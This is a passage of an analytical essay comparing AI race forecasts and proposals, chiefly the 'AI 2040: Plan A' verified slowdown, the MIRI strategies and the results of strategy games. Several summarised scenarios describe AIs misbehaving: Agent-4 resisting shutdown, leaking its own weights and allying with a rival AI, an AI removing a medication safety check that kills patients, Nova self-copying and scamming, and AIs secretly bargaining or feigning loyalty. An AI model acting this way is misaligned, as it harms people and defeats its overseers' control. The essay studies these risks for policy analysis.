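If both countries slowed down together, neither would have to give up its lead to be careful. The forecasts differ on whether that could happen. Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". In *AI 2027*, only the AIs manage to negotiate a treaty. In "AI 2040: Plan A", a July 2026 scenario by the same team, Washington and Beijing agree to slow down years before anyone builds superintelligence.

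### Why a treaty might not hold

Aschenbrenner thinks governments will negotiate seriously about superintelligence only once they believe in it. He expects that by then they will also believe a country a few months behind could stay behind forever, so each side will be tempted to cheat on a deal and will expect the other to cheat too.

Aschenbrenner expects an AI treaty to be fragile because a few months of secret work could bring a decisive advantage. He contrasts this with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union made large cuts but kept thousands of warheads each, so a country that secretly built more would still have faced destruction if it attacked. He thinks an AI treaty would be more like an agreement to cut both arsenals to zero, under which the first country to build a few bombs could have threatened the other at will.

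The treaty's fragility depends on how long a cheating country would need to reach superintelligence and how quickly the other would notice. The treaty could last if cheating takes ten years and detection takes one, but it would be useless if cheating takes two months and detection takes three. Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate either time for a world in which each country inspects the other's data centres.

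He also assumes that a successful cheat would control the AI it built. Kokotajlo disagrees in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks AIs built under current conditions, unlike nuclear weapons, would more likely than not turn on their makers. A government that shared this view would have less to gain from cheating. But fear may not remove the temptation to cheat, as a commenter argued under the AI Futures Project's announcement of its new scenario. Two frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, and each could still gain an advantage by going slightly over it.

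In *AI 2027*, the obstacle to a deal between humans is mostly political. Consensus-1, the AI that enforces the later treaties, stops the two countries from cheating each other, but people then have to trust the AIs that designed it.

### How Plan A would work

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A" as "the least bad plan we currently know of". Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario assumes the American government makes only good decisions, while all other countries act in their own interest and try to thwart the United States when that benefits them.

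In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 presidential election, and a series of shocks from new models convinces officials in Washington that they have lost control of events. They still fear that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down alone, so the President proposes joint limits. The two countries reach a deal about a year before AI could fully automate coding.

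Under Plan A, China agrees because it has similar fears and because it is losing, so an enforced tie is attractive. One commenter objected that this treats China as a single person, when its citizens would become rich but its leaders would lose power over them. Another participant replied that those leaders are on course to lose the race, which would put them in greater danger.

The deal starts with advanced AI chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories make, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. Inspectors make sure that new chips go only to licensed buyers. The governments find existing chips by using sales records and looking for buildings that consume a power plant's worth of electricity. Alexander gives the project's estimate that they would find 98.5% of the chips. The governments then move these to licensed data centres,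 where the other side's inspectors can check how the chips are used.

The monitoring equipment doesn't fully exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take a year or two to get ready. According to 80,000 Hours, the first batch would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The price is therefore a minor obstacle compared with persuading either government to admit inspectors.

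Data centres that serve customers keep customers' conversations private, but slow connections between the chips make these centres very inefficient for training. Companies must publish the training code, methods and experiments from their research data centres, though they keep the model weights secret. The plan calls this *total research transparency*, which *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as the plan's "beating heart". It lets outside scientists look for dangerous practices and for loyalties a company has hidden in its AI. It also weakens the commercial reason to rush, because competitors can copy each discovery.

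Unfortunately, anyone running a secret project can copy the discoveries too. One of Plan A's authors estimates the trade-off in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*:

| Arrangement | Share of AI progress a secret project could use | Share of safety-relevant information the world receives |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors release agreed safety information | 24% | 40% |
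| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

Each country regulates its own companies, but both raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time. They try to get most of the progress from additional chips, because inspectors can guard chips more easily than ideas. Plentiful compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as keeping AIs reasoning in readable English, which OpenBrain gives up in *AI 2027* to move faster.

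The extra chips would make a new race much faster if the deal collapsed. The United States therefore builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips need regular "continue" messages from the rival country to keep running. If either side breaks the deal, the other can cut off the messages or destroy the data centres. The project calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*. Each country also keeps a protected reserve of chips, in roughly the proportions that existed before the deal.

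The odd locations are chosen so that nobody would have to fire a missile at American soil to destroy an American data centre. One in Mongolia would be very hard to defend against China, so the Americans would probably destroy it themselves as they left. A commenter noted that Mongolia's whole grid supplies only about two gigawatts, but Kokotajlo's team expects new power stations to be built there along with the data centres.

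### Why superintelligence waits until 2040

In the mid-2030s the two countries pause AI development when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. At that level, heavily guarded data centres could probably contain even a misaligned AI. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment while other AIs and people watch them.

Kokotajlo now calls the three months that alignment takes in *AI 2027* absurdly short for such a deep problem. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve it even in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy expert-level AIs, each thinking at 100 times human speed, might solve it in a few years. This estimate assumes that people can tell which AIs are trustworthy.

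In the scenario, around 2040 people give AIs they consider fully aligned the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after. The date is partly a storytelling choice. Alexander writes that if the AIs ask to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should agree.

The proposed handover comes sooner than that because arms control agreements tend to fall apart. The war in Ukraine disrupted New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in 2026. Any chips hidden from inspectors would also keep working. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors couldn't watch them all. Waiting about a decade is a compromise between these dangers and the time that alignment needs.

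Even during the slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have paid work. A payment to every citizen would replace their wages.

### The plans the authors reject

*AI 2040* sets out five choices for an American president:

| Plan | What the United States does | Main problem, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races at full speed | There is no time to solve alignment |
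| C | Spends a few months of its lead on safety | Only modest rules fit into a few months |
| B | Does the same and also tries to hold China back | It risks escalation |
| S | Agrees with China to shut down advanced AI development | The agreement will probably break down |
| A | Agrees with China on a verified slowdown | It is safer, but may also break down |

Aschenbrenner's plan is closest to Plan C, though he hopes for a two-year lead. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* combines Plans B and C, because OpenBrain uses up its lead while the United States sabotages DeepCent. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, negotiations with China fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance. An American president could remove that obstacle by admitting Chinese inspectors.

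The choice between A and S is closer, and the AI Futures Project concedes that S might be better. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement that shows what a shutdown could involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and ban both research that advances towards superintelligence and training runs above 10^24 operations. Most of the Claude models of 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a threshold 100 times higher than the draft's limit. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist.

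*Five counterintuitive insights* argues that a ten-year shutdown could achieve less than five years of well-managed progress would. Researchers can learn more about aligning advanced AIs when they have fairly advanced AIs to study and to assist them. If a shutdown ended early, the race could resume with more chips than before and little progress on alignment. The post gives a 95% chance of a great future after ten years of well-executed Plan A, 50% after ten years of crude limits on compute, and 20% with no slowdown.

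The 95% applies only if the plan goes well, and the same post cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If a broken deal left the world no better off than racing, the overall chance of a great future would be about 58%. A crude slowdown could break down too, so Plan A still looks better, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

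One commenter on the project's thread proposed making a shutdown harder to reverse by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. Rebuilding them might take 10 to 20 years, so the governments would have time to repair a broken agreement. The project replied that this is "plausibly as good or better" than Plan A. Its main reservation was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world that had given up most of its computing power.

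### How dangerous a secret project would be

A passage from the project's research, quoted by a commenter under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute from inspectors (80% confidence interval). This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States discovers the diversion later.

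In the branch of *AI 2040* where China cheats, the country has hidden about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those are used for AI research. The secret project therefore has about a two-hundredth of the research compute.

A commenter asked why China would need more than ten years for work that an open race would finish in about one. The project answered that progress depends heavily on compute, and its rules of thumb support this. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*, Kokotajlo guesses that a tenth of the compute makes progress about three times slower. By that rule, a year's work would take about 12 years with a two-hundredth of the compute. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson quotes a steeper estimate from the project, that progress slows fivefold for every tenfold cut in compute.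 The same work would then take 40 years.

These figures are a partial answer to Aschenbrenner's objection. If hiding a project means it takes more than a decade, there are many years in which intelligence agencies could find it or its staff could reveal it.

But the estimate assumes that AI research will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. With 500,000 H100s, China could train a strong model almost immediately, since a training run of 10^26 operations would take about six days, but it would lack the chips to run large numbers of AI researchers and their experiments. If somebody found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, the 12 years could shrink to months, and total research transparency would let China read how to do it.

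Several commenters therefore want to restrict the publication of AI research. The authors reply that Plan A does slow algorithmic progress, both through regulation and by making new discoveries less profitable. According to a commenter, Dean has since accepted that most of the slowdown must come from regulation. Another commenter doubts that regulation can achieve this. In his hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its AI slightly smarter, and everyone copies it before American regulators have understood it and alerted the President. He expects regulation to slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and would rather control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

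*Five counterintuitive insights* estimates an overall risk of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other countries to respond. That is surprisingly high for a project that should need more than a decade, so the estimate presumably includes considerable doubt about the model. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

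### If a country breaks the deal openly

Open defection could be much faster, because the defecting country would already have a vast number of chips. Davidson compares them to dry tinder piled up in a city with a fire at its gates. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

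With Kokotajlo's factor of three, the explosion would take about four and a half days in 2040. Either way, inspectors, generals and politicians would have hardly any time to react. Countries could also defect by using published algorithms that the agreement had banned.

Destroying the new data centres is meant to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that governments would do it in time. The cheating country might disable the monitoring or the chips' shutdown mechanism, and could copy its model weights elsewhere before the attack. Its rival would also have a strong reason not to start the destruction. The same reluctance makes nuclear deterrence work, but in Plan A it would protect the country that cheated.

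In a scenario where the United States cheats in 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. If both countries lose everything except their protected reserves, China's compute falls from more than half of America's to a tenth. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to prevent the United States from soon rebuilding, and the United States would do the same to China. Davidson expects business and the public to put immense pressure on both governments not to carry out the strikes. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide whether to strike as the stock of chips grows, which would remove the hesitation but would mean trusting AIs with an act of war.

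Kokotajlo sees the destruction scheme as a fail-safe, and says the countries could carry out Plan A without it, though at greater risk. He thinks frightened governments might well fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway if the deal collapsed. Placing the data centres near the rival makes it easier to destroy them without starting a larger war. But this answers Davidson's worry only if governments notice the cheating and become frightened quickly enough.

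Davidson prefers to start the slowdown with a ban on new chips and chip factories, then let capabilities rise slowly through better algorithms. His best argument is that the world could add chips later if needed, whereas governments would find it very hard to destroy chips that were already earning money. The drawback is that algorithms leak and may produce AIs whose reasoning people can't read. *Additional research for Plan A* invites scenarios with stricter compute limits and says these would be easier to enforce.

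Davidson also worries that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in compute and give it all the published algorithms, leaving it much better placed to win if the race resumed. Aschenbrenner would consider that a reason to reject the deal. Davidson still sympathises with Plan A overall, because he thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese domination.

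### What changed after AI 2027

The biggest change is in the assumption about political will. *AI 2027* forecasts leaders who refuse to stop, whereas Plan A assumes an American president wise enough to make a deal. The assumptions differ because Plan A is a proposal rather than a forecast. Its authors have little more faith in real presidents than before. They give something like Plan A only a 5% to 20% chance, and Kokotajlo expects that people won't solve the problems in time.

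The treatment of verification changed more between *AI 2027* and Plan A. In *AI 2027*, the engineers only think that inspections could work. Plan A estimates how many chips inspectors would miss, what the equipment would cost and how long cheating would take. These estimates come from research and modelling, but no country has tested such a system against someone determined to cheat.

Plan A also requires less trust. Kokotajlo points out that the United States and the Soviet Union planned the war against Germany together while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, correcting the arrangement as they go. But the wartime allies had a common enemy, and Washington and Beijing would have to see misaligned AI as one too.

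A reader commenting on the project's announcement thinks the politics are still oversimplified, because a candidate who wants to look tough on AI could promise to take over the companies, which is easier to explain than a treaty with China. The reader also doubts that a government frightened enough to sign such a treaty would leave superintelligence in private hands. A government takeover would undermine Plan A's aim of spreading power among many companies and countries.

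### Talks and proposals in 2026

The two governments are somewhat closer to an agreement than when *AI 2027* appeared. Trump and Xi have agreed on dialogue and "joint guardrails", but these fall far short of letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

The companies have also become more open to limits. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that OpenAI and Anthropic broadly supported their employees' July statement on slowing down together. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

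This resembles Plan A's rising ceiling, but it needs a good way to measure how capable an AI is. Pachocki suggests pretraining loss, which would be easy to check. But capabilities rose across three versions of Claude Sonnet while their loss barely changed, so a limit based on loss could have let all three through. Plan A would have the same difficulty setting its ceiling, although its inspectors could see how each company had trained its models.

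An agreement among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones, but it might still slow them down. Kokotajlo regrets that almost nothing important happens in *AI 2040* before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. For example, it could require companies to use at least 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving at most 20% for research. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers build heavily on American progress. If he is right, the United States could begin a slowdown before China agrees to one, but a long slowdown would still need China's agreement once Chinese companies could advance on their own.

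## Scenarios and exercises that start from other assumptions

Rewriting a scenario with a different assumption is a rough way to find out how much of the story depends on it. *AI 2027* has one clear American leader, a theft that brings China close, and governments that can't agree. Other writers have changed each of these assumptions. Some organisers have also run the race as a game, so that no single author chooses every move.

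### When three American companies are close together

The AI Futures Project's 2026 follow-up to *AI 2027* puts two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, a month behind OpenBrain and has Agent-4 resist a shutdown. China still starts more than six months behind and steals Agent-2.

Because the race is close, the companies sell powerful models early to attract investment. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's AI to update the software in its medication dispensers. The AI removes a safety check to make the software faster, knowing that this could cause overdoses, and four patients die. After protests and new government oversight, NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 3% at OpenBrain. Elaris keeps its AI's reasoning in readable text for as long as it can, but eventually stops because this slows its research too much.

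In September, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to find out that it is disloyal. It does much of the company's security work and uses that position to let Chinese hackers steal its weights, then forms an alliance with DeepCent's AI. The President has Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, test each other for misalignment. The results are ambiguous, but the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the same decision leaves the Americans with a much weaker model, but here they still have Elara-3, which is aligned. China nevertheless takes the lead in November, because Agent-4 has improved the Chinese AI.

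Agent-4 has meanwhile copied itself out of DeepCent. It publishes its weights and offers help to several dozen governments. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. The three AIs then make a deal that gives China's AI half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter to hold for the United States and its allies. Governments sign a public arms control treaty that at first shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute. Decades later, an American-led world government has replaced the Chinese one.

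This is close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which surprised the main author. He had tried an ending without a treaty-enforcing AI, and another in which that AI protected the interests of many nations, but couldn't make either work. He doesn't know whether this was because of how the world works or only because of the limits of his imagination. He also thinks the treaty could easily have collapsed and led to a world war, and he chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model.

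It is hard to say how much the extra companies matter. More companies improve the chance that at least one builds an aligned AI. But the scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the government more competent, so the better result may have little to do with the number of companies. A closer race might have made OpenBrain more reckless, but it spends only 3% of its compute on alignment in both stories.

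One commenter doubted that four deaths would change anyone's mind and guessed that it would take about 10,000. If so, the public might not put enough pressure on the government to stop Agent-4. Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but took them seriously because similar things happen "quite often" in the group's exercises.

### Five futures from nine yes-or-no questions

*The future of AI* contains five scenarios, each with two endings, that the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, finished in April 2025. Its team listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and turned nine of them into yes-or-no questions. These include whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China,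 sign binding limits.

Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. It then revised the stories using comments from outside experts. It assigned no probabilities because it wanted policymakers to prepare for every scenario, not just the most likely.

The method covers more possibilities than a single story, but the team's views still shape the result. The team ruled out an arms race in which AI doesn't speed up research, because it thought governments wouldn't then treat AI as a security priority. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts, so the scenarios aren't fully independent of *AI 2027*. The questions are also too coarse to distinguish a two-month lead from an eleven-month one, although the argument about slowing down for safety depends on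 the difference.

Two of the scenarios have hardly any race. In "Plateau", training data runs short and progress stalls. By 2027 officials no longer expect AI to decide wars, and talk of an arms race fades. It ends with either a mild slump in the industry or a wave of cybercrime, after hackers remove the safeguards from a freely available model. In "Big AI", AI agents are useful but still need supervision, and a shortage of chips leaves China more than a year behind the United States. Neither government starts a full arms race, because AI isn't decisive in war. Europe either builds a competitive alternative or comes to depend on a few American companies.

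"Take-off" has the fastest progress. AI takes over its own development, and both governments back their leading companies and postpone work on safety. In one ending, there is abundance and machines govern. In the other, the AIs turn out to have been only pretending to serve people.

In "Arms race", both governments treat AI as a matter of national survival. China steals American model weights in early 2027 and catches up by June, but soon falls behind again because its infrastructure is weaker. In July 2028 it publicly proposes a pause on military AI. The United States refuses because nobody could verify the pause. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, it refuses because it is winning. Better inspection technology might have changed the American decision in "Arms race", but probably not the one in *AI 2027*.

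China then either invades Taiwan or blockades it. The invasion leads to a war in which automated systems retaliate within seconds and both sides hit data centres. The blockade leads to a nuclear standoff and a shaky truce, with inspectors from the European Union and neutral countries. The team originally planned only the war, and added the truce after experts argued that the two powers might act with more restraint.

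"Diplomacy" begins with an accident in which an AI called Nova, told by a user to make money quickly, copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000, mostly through online scams. The damage is small, but the incident frightens the public and puts AI safety at the top of diplomatic agendas. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, though both continue to develop them internally.

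Both endings of "Diplomacy" start from that agreement. In the good one, researchers find a reliable way to detect deception in October 2029 and a way to prevent scheming six months later. A licensing treaty with inspections follows in 2031. In the bad one, AI reasoning becomes unreadable and alignment research falls behind. In 2031 the American government lets a company use its most advanced research AI in secure government data centres, China does the same within days, and generals on both sides treat the competition as a sprint. The agreement gives researchers time in both endings, but it lasts only in the one where they make a breakthrough. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* also depends on a lucky breakthrough.

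### Four strategies and what they need

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team published in May 2025, compares four broad strategies without following any of them month by month. The team rates the dangers of each, including "lock-in", in which a harmful order such as a global dictatorship becomes permanent.

| Strategy | What it needs | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
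|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | International agreement, and the means to monitor and stop dangerous projects | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | A large lead, strong security, no war and an aligned AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Defences that keep up with attackers, and governments that stay in the background | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals that can see a dangerous project and disrupt it in time | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

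The team bases the US National Project partly on Aschenbrenner's plan. Even with an aligned AI, the government would have to turn its lead into dominance over other countries without letting a small group seize power at home. Light-Touch is the scenario closest to the situation in 2025. The team considers it unstable because they expect governments to step in once AI matters to national security.

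The team prefers a halt. Countries would first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop AI development. They could do this before agreeing on when to use it. The halt might last for decades. The team cites the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as partial precedents. But it acknowledges that the technologies countries have given up usually had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful up to the point where development has to stop.

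The ratings are judgements, and they favour the halt in that they seem to be based on a halt that happens and holds. The table lists the difficulty of achieving one only as a drawback. The National Project's risk ratings are high largely because it could fail in many ways. A reader who thinks alignment is easy would rate its risk of losing control lower, but could still agree that it risks war and tyranny.

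### 43 games of Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, a game first developed in Britain, players rather than a scenario writer decide what both governments do. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) look back on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. It can keep either choice secret. All the teams commit to their moves before a facilitator decides what happens. When a team deploys the most advanced AI on the chart, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

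Players constantly stole model weights or research secrets, often catching their victims unprepared late in the game. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so no single team won. In quite a few games, the second-place side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, which supports the warning that a large lead could provoke a war.

The American team was often preoccupied with elections. When a Republican president replaced a Democrat, agreements with other countries usually suffered. American companies deceived their government much more often than Chinese companies did. Players representing China worked closely with their company, took it over more easily and tended to put more effort into safety. But in about a third of the most recent games, China used force against Taiwan to take its chip factories, which slowed AI development without stopping it.

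Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build advanced AI jointly, and usually at least one team broke it. Talks near the end of the game mostly failed for lack of time. The games that went well almost always involved cooperation, and it helped if the players paused before anyone had built artificial general intelligence. Once a team had the most advanced AI, it never delayed deployment over immediate safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

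Running the games made the facilitators more worried about war. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They now think that guaranteeing the independence of both democracies and dictatorships is critical to preventing war. The failed talks in these games suggest that the similar promise Aschenbrenner proposes making to China might come too late.

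### Other exercises

The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times, with players who included researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence, which is sometimes aligned with human intentions and sometimes not. In some games, governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power. There are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate into a third world war. The project has published these outcomes only in outline, without counts, so readers can't tell whether peaceful outcomes are common or rare.

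RAND's exercises have a narrower purpose. Every participant plays a senior American official, and the group has to advise the President on a sudden AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". This design can show how officials might handle an emergency, but not how a rival would respond, because no one plays China.

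### Why games are weak evidence

People who play an AI race game expect AI to become powerful, whereas a real government may doubt it for years. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising groups included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players in the AI Futures Project's exercise start with a superhuman coder, so they don't have to decide whether to believe in one.

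Players also have little time. Games of Intelligence Rising averaged under five hours, so players had perhaps an hour to play through two years of history. They didn't have to consult ministries or answer to voters, and a war in the game killed no one. Real leaders would have more time to negotiate and much more to lose.

The organisers' rules also determine many of the results. A government in Intelligence Rising gets two policy actions every two years, which helps explain why governments seem slow. The designers deliberately let companies race ahead unless governments act early. Facilitators made nationalisation harder for the American team, and then observed that China nationalised more easily. The last two rules may be realistic, but the game's results can't be used to confirm them.

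Gruetzemacher and his colleagues acknowledge other limits. The three facilitators also helped design the game and interpreted the results, and written reports exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The games' portrayal of China as careful is therefore mainly evidence of how Westerners interested in AI imagine the Chinese government.

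The players' refusal to delay deployment is harder to dismiss, because many of them knew and cared about the dangers of AI, which should have made them more cautious than real executives. But the choice often came on the last turn, when a team that waited might never get to use its AI, whereas a real company could deploy a year later.

### The assumptions side by side

The table compares these scenarios and games with the two central forecasts. It includes the two scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations' set in which relations between governments matter most. Leads are American leads over China unless otherwise noted.

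| Scenario or game | Lead | Theft | Caution | Agreement | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Two years, if the plan works | Could erase the lead | The leader spends part of its lead on safety | An offer to China once America is clearly winning | Democracies win |
| *AI 2027*, race | Two months at the vote | China steals Agent-2 | Quick fixes only | A treaty that AIs design | Extinction |
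| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Two months, all of it spent | China steals Agent-2 | Three months of alignment work | A secret bargain between AIs and a public treaty | American-led world government |
| Three close American companies | Over six months at first; American rivals are one month apart | China steals Agent-2, then Agent-4 with its help | The President stops Agent-4 | A secret bargain between AIs and a public treaty | American-led world government, with a quarter of space |
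| "Diplomacy" | Not specified | Minor | High after the Nova accident | Limits on releases, then licensing in the good ending | Controlled AI, or a new sprint |
| "Arms race" | Narrow, and briefly gone in 2027 | China steals model weights | Safety comes second | None, or a truce with inspectors | War, or an uneasy balance |
| Off Switch and Halt | Not needed | Controls must stop AI from spreading | A halt, perhaps for decades | Binding and international | Development resumes when it is safe |
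| US National Project | Must be large | Security must prevent it | Limited by the race | America imposes its terms | American dominance, if nothing goes wrong |
| Light-Touch | Under threat from theft | Likely | Left to companies | None | Unstable |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals hold the leader back | Security must stop terrorists but not rival states | Comes from fear of attack | Deterrence, perhaps a treaty later | Slow progress, or escalation |
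| Intelligence Rising | Often gone by the last turn | Very common | No team delays deployment | Rare, and usually broken | Often conflict or a roll of the dice |
| *AI 2027* exercise | Close race from the start | China has the weights at the start | Varies | No published figures | Usually superintelligence, aligned or not |
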